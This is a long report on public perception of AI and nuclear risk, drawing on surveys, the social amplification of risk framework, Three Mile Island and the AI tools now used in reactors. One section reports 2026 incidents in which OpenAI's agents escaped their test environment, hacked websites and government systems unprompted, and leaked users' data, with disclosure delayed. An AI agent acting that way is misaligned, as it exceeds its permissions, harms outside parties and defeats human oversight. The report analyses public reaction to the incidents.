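The same team also asked 119 academic AI researchers to rate the 71 statements, and compared their ratings with the public's in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025). The table gives both groups' average ratings for eight of the statements.

| In ten years, AI … | Public: risk | Public: benefit | Public: value | Experts: risk | Experts: benefit | Experts: value |
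|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| decides about our death | 51 | −43 | −51 | 24 | −25 | −58 |
| makes political decisions | 63 | −31 | −50 | 55 | −5 | −29 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 57 | −24 | −46 | 44 | −33 | −51 |
| decides on medical treatments | 46 | 6 | −15 | 13 | 55 | 39 |
| autonomously takes off, flies and lands airplanes | 37 | 14 | −7 | −13 | 49 | 44 |
| determines the construction and infrastructure of our cities | 14 | 20 | 8 | −6 | 52 | 36 |
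| carries out medical diagnoses | 21 | 32 | 16 | 5 | 54 | 61 |
| improves our health | 5 | 31 | 24 | −19 | 61 | 56 |

The public disliked three developments about equally: AI deciding about death, AI making political decisions and humans losing control of AI. They rated decisions about death the least useful of all 71 developments, but saw political decisions as riskier. They also thought it fairly unlikely that AI would decide about death (−33), but somewhat likely that humans would lose control of AI (18).

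The statement about AI in medical diagnosis had the highest benefit rating in the survey. The statement that AI decides on treatments had more than twice the perceived risk, and its value rating was 31 points lower. A wrong diagnosis can be as deadly as a wrong treatment, so people may be objecting to AI making the decision. The survey can't confirm this, because the two statements differ in other ways too.

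Answers to another question also suggest that people care about control. When asked to choose the main focus for governing AI, 45 per cent of the German public picked human control and supervision. Transparency came next with 13 per cent, and only 5 per cent chose robustness and security. If people mainly feared that AI would break down, we might expect more of them to choose robustness.

None of the 71 statements mentions a nuclear plant or an electricity grid. The statement closest to closed-loop control of a dangerous machine is about airplanes, and the public rated it as moderately risky and slightly undesirable. This reaction was much milder than the one to AI in politics, even though a plane crash can kill hundreds of people at once. Decades of autopilot use may have made people more accepting, in which case the result would be a poor guide to how they would view AI controlling a reactor.

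### Experts and the weight of risk

On average, the experts thought the 71 developments more likely than the public did (25 versus 13), less risky (19 versus 35) and more useful (15 versus −5). The experts still rated their value slightly negative (−4, versus the public's −20).

Brauner and colleagues also compared how the two groups weigh risk against benefit, this time using each person's average ratings, rather than each statement's, to predict value. Risk counted about half as much as benefit among the public (weights of −0.361 and 0.703) and about a third as much among experts (−0.195 and 0.623). If a development seems ten points riskier, a typical member of the public therefore needs about five extra points of benefit to value it as much as before, and a typical expert needs about three.

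The size of this gap is uncertain. The study included only 119 experts, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for their risk weight is wide, from about 0.08 to 0.31. At the upper end, experts would give risk half the weight of benefit, just as the public does. Each person also rated 15 randomly chosen statements, so someone who got grimmer ones would have a higher average risk and a lower average value, whatever their outlook. When the researchers compared statements instead of people, the two groups gave risk almost the same weight (0.483 for experts and 0.504 for the public), and experts differed mainly in giving more weight to benefit.

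Even a precise estimate wouldn't show which group is right. No fact about AI determines how much benefit should make up for a given risk, and people who expect others to collect the benefits have good reason to demand more. Facts could show whether the risk ratings are accurate, but the survey had no record of actual harm to check them against.

Experts presumably know more about how AI works, but they have also chosen careers in it. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and published email addresses. Most were in Germany, 93 of the 119 were men, and 62 described themselves as "well-informed" or as having only basic knowledge. Experts may also face different risks from the public, and respondents rated the risk to themselves. For the statement that AI "threatens my professional future", experts put the risk at −13 and the public at 15, and both groups could be right about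 themselves.

The experts did, however, see more risk than the public in criminal misuse (78 against 68), in AI that writes news independently (70 against 50) and in AI that favours certain groups of people (62 against 38). MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 other specialists, reports as its first main finding that many AI risks could be catastrophic.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

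Some critics fear that warnings about human extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. If they are right, dread of a distant catastrophe could make the public less attentive to faulty software in a hospital.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or promoted its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

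Worrying about one AI threat therefore doesn't seem to make a person worry less about others. But the experiments measured what people thought after reading a few headlines. Newspapers and parliaments have limited space and time, so discussing extinction could still reduce the attention they give to other subjects.

### Concern in 2026

By autumn 2026, most Americans were uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24–28 September. Sixty-four per cent thought AI technology in the US was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans.

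ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll conducted with the Washington Post and Ipsos, using Ipsos's online KnowledgePanel. In the poll, 57 per cent of respondents said AI was bad for society and 42 per cent said it was good. They divided almost evenly on whether it was good (50 per cent) or bad (49 per cent) for them personally.

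In the same poll, a third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, but many more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73 per cent) or eliminating many jobs (65 per cent). The fear of hacking is about attacks by AI, not about AI that a power company might use itself.

Opinion had become more negative since 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent in a year, returning to about its 2023 level of 40 per cent. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows no clear change between early and mid-2026. Its two polls covered 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, most of them the same people. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the US over ten years went from 42 to 39 per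 cent, well within the margin of error.

These polls offered different answer options, so the difference between 39 per cent in summer and 57 per cent in October does not show that hostility jumped. Gallup's respondents could say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 per cent did. Annenberg also offered a middle answer, which 35 per cent chose. In the ABC poll, 99 per cent chose one side or the other, so the 57 per cent must include many people who would have chosen a middle option if offered one.

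The polls also give mixed evidence on whether familiarity makes people more accepting of AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54 per cent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its impact to be negative, compared with 29 per cent of frequent users. Using AI might reassure people, or people who already like it might use it more. Gallup found that the share of Americans who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 to 70 per cent in two years, while attitudes became more negative over the past year.

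The findings on age are also mixed. Older people in the German survey saw more risk in AI, but the youngest adults were the most negative in all three American polls that asked for an overall view of it. Gallup found that 47 per cent of those aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 27 per cent in 2024.

National averages also combine people with very different views. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, used a statistical method to group 5,255 American adults by their patterns of answers to a Pew Research Center survey. The most worried of the four groups, which they called "Extreme Alarm", made up 29 per cent of the population. People in the more worried groups also saw dangerous driving as a bigger problem in their communities. Part of what looks like fear of AI may therefore be a general tendency to see the world as dangerous.

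### What a poll about "AI" leaves open

A hospital manager can't infer from the ABC poll's 57 per cent whether patients would object to software that helps read their scans, because a person can believe AI harms society overall and still welcome it in radiology.

In the Annenberg surveys, expectations of AI varied widely by subject. The surveys asked about AI's likely impact in 13 areas, some in spring and others in summer. Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive impact than a negative one, with a gap of 41 percentage points. Negative answers led by 63 points for personal privacy and data security, and by 24 points for household utility costs. The list did not include the use of AI to run the grid.

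Attitudes to different parts of AI can also change separately. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 per cent, while expectations of AI's overall impact barely moved. A poll that asked only one of these questions would have given a misleading picture of how American attitudes to AI were changing.

Like pollsters, academic researchers have most often asked about AI without specifying a use, and those answers are especially hard to apply to a control room. In the review of 251 studies by Biały and colleagues, the largest category is perception of and trust in AI in general, with 99 studies. Security and healthcare come next, followed by public administration with 21 studies and automated decision-making with 18. Autonomous vehicles, perhaps the closest category to software that controls dangerous machinery, have 10, and energy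 has no category.

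## How does an incident become a public alarm?

Opinion polls and maps of dread record what people think at one moment, but they don't explain why one accident can change the course of an industry while another, with far more victims, drops out of the news in a week. In 1988 Roger Kasperson, a geographer at Clark University in Massachusetts, and seven colleagues, including Slovic, proposed a framework called the social amplification of risk to explain why hazards that experts considered minor sometimes caused great public concern and expense.

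### From event to ripple

The name comes from communications engineering, where an amplifier receives a weak signal and sends out a stronger one. The process usually starts with an event, such as an accident, a leaked report or a scientific finding. Few people experience the event themselves. Most receive a signal about it, made up of messages and images passed along by what the framework calls stations. A station can be the scientist who measures a leak, the agency that issues a statement, the newspaper that prints it or the neighbour who mentions it. Each one selects some of the information, interprets it and passes it on, which can strengthen or weaken the signal.

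Kasperson and colleagues thought a signal grows when there is a lot of information, when experts dispute it in public, when the presentation is dramatic and when the words carry frightening associations. People then interpret what they hear with mental shortcuts, take cues from the groups they belong to, and ask what the event means for the future.

Their reactions have further consequences, known as ripple effects. *Media amplification under the floodlight* (Bryce, Dowling and colleagues, 2025) lists boycotts, protests, stigma, stricter regulation and economic losses among them. The ripples reach the victims first, then the company responsible, and later may reach the whole industry or even unrelated technologies.

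A signal event is an incident that people read as a warning of worse to come, however much direct harm it causes. Slovic's 1987 article compared a train wreck with a small accident at a nuclear reactor. A wreck may kill many people, but it reveals little about future risk because people understand how trains crash. A small reactor accident may lead people to think that the reactor's operators don't understand it. Hazards that score high on dread and unknown risk should therefore produce more signal events than familiar ones.

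Attenuation is the weakening of a risk signal, so that a serious hazard draws little concern. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, is a standard example. It causes lung cancer, but it has no smell, no company is to blame for it, and its harm isn't tied to a single disaster. News organisations can also attenuate a risk by playing it down or ignoring it, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the danger. Bryce and colleagues point out that an editor may drop a story because a rival ran it first.

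### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators failed at one of the two reactors on Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the core melted.

The containment building held nearly all the radioactive material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that the about two million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, roughly a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. The accident killed nobody at the time, and most later studies found no clear effect on cancer rates, although a few researchers disagree.

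The alarm peaked two days later, and officials did much to raise it. A helicopter crew measured a high radiation level directly above one of the plant's vents. Commission staff far from the site misunderstood the reading and recommended an evacuation. Pennsylvania's governor, Richard Thornburgh, then advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. The advice applied to only a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left. Over the following weekend, some of the commission's experts feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode, and reporters publicized this fear. The experts were wrong, because the reactor didn't contain enough oxygen for an explosion.

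*The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened in American cinemas 12 days before the accident, so the public also had a story to compare it with.

The clean-up after the Three Mile Island accident took about 14 years and cost around $1 billion, and the undamaged reactor next door stayed shut until 1985. Slovic quoted an estimate of $500 billion for the total cost to the industry and society, including stricter rules and more expensive fuels. He thought the accident might even have made people more hostile to other complex technologies, such as genetic engineering.

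That estimate almost certainly overstates the accident's effect. American utilities had been cancelling reactor orders since the mid-1970s, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected, so some of the decline would have happened anyway. Some of the public alarm was also reasonable, even though the radiation dose was tiny. Half a reactor core had melted, and the operators had made the accident worse because their training and instruments hadn't prepared them for it. Many engineers, too, concluded that reactors were less safe than they had thought.

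### Amplified from what?

The anthropologist Steve Rayner raised this difficulty as soon as the framework appeared. An engineer can compare an amplifier's input with its output, and Rayner worried that the metaphor implied a true risk, which society then distorts. The public response to Three Mile Island was enormous compared with the radiation dose, but it may have been about right given what the accident revealed about the chance of a worse one. Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, complained that the framework drew attention to exaggerated fears and encouraged officials to calm them, when neglected hazards might matter more.

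Kasperson, Slovic and two colleagues answered their critics in a 2003 review of 15 years of research. They denied that a single true baseline always exists, especially in heated political disputes, and said that the term "amplification" had always covered weakening as well as strengthening. In their view, risk is partly a real threat of harm and partly a product of culture and experience.

This position is philosophically reasonable, but in practice, researchers can't easily show that anyone has amplified anything without a baseline. Bryce and colleagues report that the field still lacks clear criteria for judging whether amplification has occurred.

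Critics have also objected that the framework describes more than it predicts. Its users can explain an uproar over an accident by saying the stations amplified it, and indifference by saying they attenuated it, so no outcome could prove the framework wrong. The researchers who proposed it largely conceded this. They called it a framework rather than a theory, accepted that it may be too general to test as a whole, and defended it as a way to connect separate lines of research and suggest narrower hypotheses.

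In 1992 Ortwin Renn and colleagues who had helped develop the framework analysed 128 hazard events in the United States. They found that public reaction was more closely related to the number of people exposed than to the number hurt. In 2018 the psychologists Robert Jagiello and Thomas Hills gave people balanced information about either nuclear power, a dreaded topic, or food additives, a less dreaded one. Each person wrote a message for the next in a chain. The messages became more negative along the chain, especially those about nuclear power, and showing people the original balanced text again did not correct the drift. The experiment supports the claim that dread makes a signal grow, at least when ordinary people pass it on.

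### Twenty years of American risk news

One way to supply the missing baseline is to compare news about one risk with news about all the others. Most earlier studies searched for a single topic, such as swine flu, and counted the articles, which shows a surge in coverage but not whether the surge was unusual. Bryce and colleagues instead searched for general words such as "uncertainty" and "harm", taken from a professional glossary of risk terms, and collected 271,854 American news articles from 2000 to 2021. Software then grouped the articles by the words they shared.

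The articles fell into 32 topics and seven categories, one of which was technology. Across two decades, the researchers found only 14 signal events, meaning events that stood out from the ordinary risk news in their category. By this measure, public alarms are rare, and most incidents that worry a company's press office will not become one.

Only two of these events, the "War on Terror" and COVID-19, spread from one category of risk news to others, and COVID-19 also reduced coverage of unrelated risks. News organisations have limited space, so attenuation can happen without anyone playing a hazard down. An AI failure in a hospital could receive less attention during a war than when there is little other news.

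The study measured newspaper coverage, so it can't show whether the same 14 events alarmed the public. It also uses "signal event" more narrowly than usual, since a jump in coverage doesn't prove that people saw a warning of worse to come. Earlier research cited by Bryce and colleagues suggests that coverage and public concern don't always follow the severity of a risk, and that heavy coverage can amplify a risk even without any one triggering event.

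### Korean news and its readers

*How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk* (Kim and Jung, 2025) compared journalists with readers. Kim and Jung collected 56,468 Korean news articles that mentioned generative AI, published by 115 outlets between January 2023 and June 2024, and 68,393 reader comments on them. All came from Naver, South Korea's largest news portal. For each article, they took up to ten comments, choosing those with the most likes minus dislikes.

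Kim and Jung used a language model to group the articles' sentences, and then the comments, by meaning. The six largest news topics were nearly all about business, including corporate uses of AI, the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, and share prices. The comments were mostly about unwelcome things, such as gaming regulation, losses on cryptocurrency and fake news. Kim and Jung conclude that the media and the public clearly perceived the risk differently. They found that the media amplified risks, but that the effect stayed largely within particular stations.

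If that is right, it is a problem for any simple version of the framework in which the public picks up its alarm from newspapers, because these readers were gloomier than the articles they were reading.

The evidence for this is weaker than the number of articles suggests. The six largest news topics contained only about 12 per cent of the 1.8 million sentences, so most of the coverage was about something else. Popular comments show what the most active readers of a news site like, which may differ from what Koreans in general believe. A comment about cryptocurrency under an article about AI may not express any view of AI's risks. The study shows that journalists and commenters talked about different things, but it does not measure how frightened either group was.

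### OpenAI's agents in 2026

An incident involving AI itself tested the framework in 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was training and testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. In July, thousands of them got out of their closed test environment, and hundreds took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) and *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) give the dates of this and several other incidents.

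| What happened | When | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents hacked an Australian agency that held data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme | June | OpenAI told the government on 10 September, and the government told the public on 23 September |
| Agents attacked Hugging Face | The week before 20 July | OpenAI had acknowledged its role by 18 August |
| Agents tried to hack other websites, including a university library | From at least March until mid-September | Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published its findings on 23 September |
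| An agent in a search test reached a public chatbot without permission | 20 September | OpenAI published a report on 25 September |

OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. It disabled the model involved, paused key parts of its training for two weeks, and on 18 August announced stricter controls. After the September escape it stopped training its most advanced models again. By then, Kahn writes, the company had acknowledged dozens more incidents, including some that affected American and Australian government websites and others in which agents had leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

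The agents that Transluce studied were looking for ordinary data. They had not been assigned to hack, but turned to it when they couldn't find the data on public web pages. Transluce reported strong evidence of such attempts as early as March, months before the earliest activity OpenAI had acknowledged, and weaker evidence from November 2025.

The Australian government didn't hear about the June attack until ten to fourteen weeks later, whereas the report on the September escape came out within five days. Nolan raises the possibilities that OpenAI hid the June attack and that it didn't know about it. Neither is reassuring, since a company that can't detect what its agents are doing can't be relied on to warn others about them.

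At Three Mile Island, residents could see the cooling towers from their gardens and received the governor's advice within days. Hardly anyone could have noticed OpenAI's agents, so the public first learned of the incidents through disclosure. For weeks, the company that caused the incidents was also the main source of information about them. A government, an independent lab and journalists then drew more attention to them. Each new disclosure also weakened the impression that the trouble was over, which is how a series of small incidents can come to look like a warning.

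Politicians and companies reacted quickly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Donald Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage.

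None of these agents was running a reactor, a grid or a hospital ward, although one victim held health data. The incidents are direct evidence of how people respond to AI that acts without permission, but they apply to AI in infrastructure only by analogy.

### The polls before and after

People's overall view of AI barely changed between spring and autumn in two Quinnipiac University polls, although it should have worsened if the incidents set off a general alarm. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of 1,397 American adults polled on 19–23 March expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34 per cent expected more good than harm. In the second poll, released on 30 September and also called *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the figures were 53 and 34 per cent.

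March's poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, and if September's was similar, the margin on the change between them is nearly 5 points. The true figure could have risen by two or three points without showing up in the polls, but a large rise is very unlikely. In April 2025 only 44 per cent had expected more harm than good, so the figure had already risen 11 points in the year before anyone outside heard of the incidents.

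Polls on the speed of AI development were just as steady. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63 per cent in February. YouGov also found 63 per cent in late July, and the AP-NORC poll found 64 per cent in late September. The three organisations offered slightly different answer options, so the near-perfect match is partly luck, but a surge in concern over those months is still unlikely.

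The CBS News polls are harder to use as a test. *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (CBS News, 2026) covers a survey of 2,064 adults on 13–15 May. In the full results (CBS News, 2026), 65 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 67 per cent doubted that government policy would make sure people used AI appropriately. In September, *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and wanted to slow its development but not stop it. None of the questions CBS News published in May were about AI acting on its own, so September's main finding can't be compared with an earlier figure and can't show whether the incidents caused the worry or followed it.

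Other results do show rising concern or anger about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a poll taken on 18–21 September, before the Australian disclosure. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. That period includes the Hugging Face attack, but also more than a year and a half of other news.

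A longer series of polls shows a 14-point rise in concern about AI in the months after the release of ChatGPT. In December 2022, 38 per cent of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that they felt more concerned than excited about AI. By August 2023 the share was 52 per cent, and it barely changed between then and June 2026, when it was again 52 per cent. News coverage of AI had surged during the rise, but AI had caused no disaster. The release of ChatGPT may have affected public opinion more than any accident since.

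### Why some measures move and others don't

The simplest explanation is that many people already expected something like this. An incident changes people's minds only as much as it surprises them. Suppose that news of an escape is five times as likely if AI companies are losing control of their systems as it is if they are not. Someone who had put the chance of this loss of control at 20 per cent should raise it to about 56 per cent, while someone who had put it at 90 per cent should raise it only to about 98 per cent. By March 2026 most Americans were pessimistic about AI, so the incidents may have confirmed their opinion rather than changed it.

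The wording of the question also matters, because Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives, and an attack on Hugging Face doesn't affect most people's daily lives. Losing a job would affect them, and fears about jobs had been growing well before the disclosures. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. A question about whether companies can control their AI would have been a better test, but pollsters tend to write such questions only after an incident has made them interesting, when it is too late to collect a baseline.

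People may also have blamed humans rather than the machines. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. In the same poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 per cent wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Someone who blames careless companies can become more supportive of regulation without changing her mind about whether AI does more harm than good.

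National totals can also hide movement in opposite directions. In YouGov's July poll, 68 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In September Labow reported 76 and 54 per cent, which widened the gap from 12 points to 22, although the national total had hardly changed. Pollsters sort people into parties differently, which may explain some of the increase. But a Republican president was arguing against a slowdown, so Kasperson and colleagues would expect this pattern if people take their cues from their own side.

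Poll results can stay flat while people's feelings grow stronger. Someone who thought in March that AI would do slightly more harm than good, and was frightened of it by September, would have given Quinnipiac the same answer both times. Rutgers's figures on anger suggest that feelings can intensify in this way, but they don't show whether this happened over the summer.

In the framework, ripple effects usually follow the public's response. In 2026, some of the largest effects came without that response first. OpenAI stopped training twice, at its own expense, while the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good stayed about the same as in March.

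## Does dread of nuclear power carry over to AI in nuclear plants?

Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of the public about AI in nuclear plants, so any answer has to start with how much dread of nuclear power itself affects people's choices. An experiment published in 2019 tested this by hiding the word "nuclear" from half of its participants.

### Hiding the name

In *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019) asked 1,226 Americans to design the country's electricity supply for 2050. According to Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power*, participants divided the supply among wind, solar, nuclear, natural gas, ordinary coal, and coal with carbon capture and storage. Their mix had to meet all of the country's demand and halve the power sector's emissions.

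According to Dove and Clark, in *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Use*, all participants saw statistics on the deaths each technology had caused, including the number killed in its worst accident. Only half of the participants also saw the technologies' names.

People who saw the names gave nuclear power a share of the supply 6.6 percentage points smaller than people who didn't. Abdulla and colleagues conclude that dread reduced the amount of nuclear generation people chose by 40 per cent. If both figures describe the same averages, nuclear power got about 16.5 per cent of the supply when unnamed (6.6 ÷ 0.4) and 9.9 per cent when named. These absolute shares are uncertain, because Pacific Standard reports instead that people who didn't see the names wanted a fleet 40 per cent larger than today's, supplying over a quarter of the country's energy.

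Both groups had the same figures, so ignorance of the safety record can't explain the gap. This casts some doubt on the common view that people would accept nuclear power if they knew how few people it has killed. Everyone's figures also included the worst accident, so the gap can't come simply from learning that reactor accidents can be very large.

The experiment measures the effect of the technologies' names, though, and a name can evoke more than dread. "Nuclear" may also suggest expensive construction, waste, weapons or a political party. Some people may have stopped believing the death figures when they saw which technology the figures described. Others may have reasoned that a future accident could be worse than any so far, which is a judgement about the evidence as much as a feeling.

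Revealing all the names together also creates a problem. The shares have to add up to 100 per cent, so a participant who loves solar power and has no feelings about reactors will still cut nuclear's share once she learns which option is solar. Naming only the nuclear option would remove this effect.

The choices were also hypothetical, so a 40 per cent cut in an imaginary electricity mix doesn't mean that the country has 40 per cent fewer reactors because of dread. Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) objected that the industry's main problem at the time was the huge cost of new plants, not public fear.

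### Nuclear power's recovery in the polls

American opinion has become much friendlier since 2019, but how friendly depends on the pollster.

| Poll | Date | What people were asked about | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisconti | May 2026 | Using nuclear energy as one way to provide electricity | 77% | 23% |
| Gallup | March 2025 | Using nuclear energy as an electricity source | 61% | 35% |
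| Gallup | March 2026 | Building a nuclear plant in their area | 45% | 53% |
| Savanta | August–September 2024 | Nuclear energy, in 23 states | 40% | 27% |

The highest figure comes from the *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026), which covered 1,016 members of an online panel. That figure equals the series' record, set in 2024. The series has close links to the industry. In *Public Opinion and Communications about Nuclear Energy*, Bisconti Research thanks the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, for setting up the programme in 1983 "to guide stakeholder communications".

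The questionnaire probably raises the figure too. In Bisconti Research's *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (2026), people said how serious a problem energy is and how important nuclear energy will be in meeting the nation's needs before they said whether they favoured it. The question was whether they favoured it as "one of the ways to provide electricity", which takes less commitment than supporting building more plants. It also had no middle option, whereas a third of Savanta's respondents were neither for nor against, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (2025).

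Gallup's independent series, reported in *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S*, confirms the direction. Support was 57 per cent in 1994 and 62 per cent in 2010. In 2016 a majority was opposed, for the only time in the series. Support then recovered to 55 per cent in 2023 and 61 per cent in 2025, close to its 2010 level. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* also reports that support for more plants rose from 43 per cent in 2020 to about six in ten in 2025.

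People are more reluctant when the plant would be near them. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that a record 46 per cent wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, but 53 per cent opposed a plant in their area, down from 63 per cent in 2001. Responses were more favourable when Bisconti asked about putting a small modular reactor (a compact, partly factory-built design) next to the nearest existing plant. Seventy per cent said this would be acceptable, though only 24 per cent had heard of such reactors.

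Much of the new support is mild. In Bisconti's survey, 65 per cent of people chose one of the two "somewhat" answers. They could presumably change their minds again, and an accident involving AI might lead them to.

### Less dread, or more benefit?

Support for nuclear power can rise because people fear it less, or because they want the electricity more and put up with the fear. In the first case, there is less dread to carry over to AI in nuclear plants. In the second, the dread remains and could reduce support again if AI makes reactors seem less controllable.

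The best evidence for the second explanation comes from yearly surveys that University of Oklahoma researchers describe in Innovation News Network. In their 2022 survey, 53 per cent of respondents rated both the risks and the benefits of nuclear energy as high, while only 20 per cent saw low risks and high benefits. That summer, more than half of those with an opinion supported new reactors for the first time in about ten years, so many supporters still thought the technology dangerous.

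The researchers also looked at which risks and benefits best predicted a person's support. Worry about an accident releasing large amounts of radiation was the strongest predictor among the risks, followed closely by worry about an accident with spent fuel. Reliable electricity was the strongest predictor among the benefits. Climate and environmental benefits had little or no effect once the other factors were taken into account.

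Bisconti's results are consistent with this. Among people who called energy a very serious problem, 44 per cent strongly favoured nuclear power, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. But a shortage of energy can't fully explain support for nuclear power, because Gallup found that the share of Americans who worried a great deal about energy fell from 47 per cent in 2022 to 35 per cent in 2025, while that support was climbing.

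Political leadership may have helped increase support for nuclear power. IPUR's *Nuclear power Understanding public perspectives* (2026) reports that in France, 29 per cent favoured building nuclear plants in 2020 and 45 per cent were opposed. By 2024, after the government had announced a large construction programme, 48 per cent were in favour and 25 per cent opposed. The Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that favours nuclear energy, argues in *Nuclear Cognition* (2022) that opinions on nuclear energy mostly reflect partisan and cultural identities. If so, these opinions can change without anyone reconsidering the risk.

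Fear of nuclear power seems to have declined somewhat. *Momentum Builds for Nuclear as Americans Push for Clean Energy Solutions* (2025), from the environmental group ecoAmerica, found that concern about health, safety and waste had fallen, although majorities were still concerned. None of these polls repeats the old dread scales, and the 2013 survey that did still placed nuclear power at the extreme. Most likely, people now see much greater benefits in nuclear power and dread it slightly less.

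Two of Bisconti's tests suggest that people are easily reminded of their old fears about nuclear power. In 2025 she showed people a graph of how close to full capacity nuclear plants run, and strong support rose from 29 to 44 per cent. In 2026 she showed them eight favourable statements, half of them about safety, and strong support rose only from 30 to 33 per cent. She suspects that the safety statements made people think of danger. The tests differed in format as well as content, and people who are asked the same question again after seeing favourable material may guess which answer the pollster wants. But if she is right, a utility that advertises AI as a safety system could remind its neighbours of the reactor's dangers.

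### What AI does in plants now

Most of the AI that American reactors adopted in 2026 handles paperwork, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* report relayed by Slashdot. One product is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which Atomic Canyon launched in August after a trial at Constellation Energy plants. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes two assistants within NIVA. One uses regulations, standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions, and the other deals with operating experience. To prepare NIVA, Atomic Canyon downloaded 53 million pages of public data from the nuclear regulator, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026).

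Nuclearn, a competitor, says it works with more than 65 American partners. Its co-founder Jerrold Vincent described its product to *IEEE Spectrum* as "ChatGPT for nuclear". Plants use it to file documents with the government faster and to look up how someone solved a similar problem years ago.

| System | Task | Stage | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIVA, Nuclearn | Searching documents and helping with paperwork | In use | Advisory |
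| NIVA troubleshooting module | Diagnosing equipment faults with engineers | Pilot planned | Advisory |
| Texas A&M assistant | Giving operators real-time insights into a reactor | Research | Advisory |
| Purdue test | Adjusting a small reactor's power | Tested | Closed loop |
| PROMETHEUS | Running a reactor autonomously | Demonstration planned | Closed loop |
| ADANES | Controlling reactors from design to decommissioning | Proposed | Unclear |

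With the troubleshooting module, NIVA would go from finding documents to "actively diagnosing physical equipment issues" alongside engineers, according to NEI Magazine. It would still be advisory, but a wrong diagnosis can do more harm than a missing document. The tool described in Texas A&M University's *Bridging AI and nuclear power for enhanced reactor safety* (2026) is for operators of advanced reactors, who would have to judge its suggestions while the plant was running.

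Closed-loop control of a reactor remains experimental. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) calls the test the first of its kind in the United States. Idaho National Laboratory and the chipmaker Nvidia are also working on PROMETHEUS, which POWER (2026) describes as a demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI.

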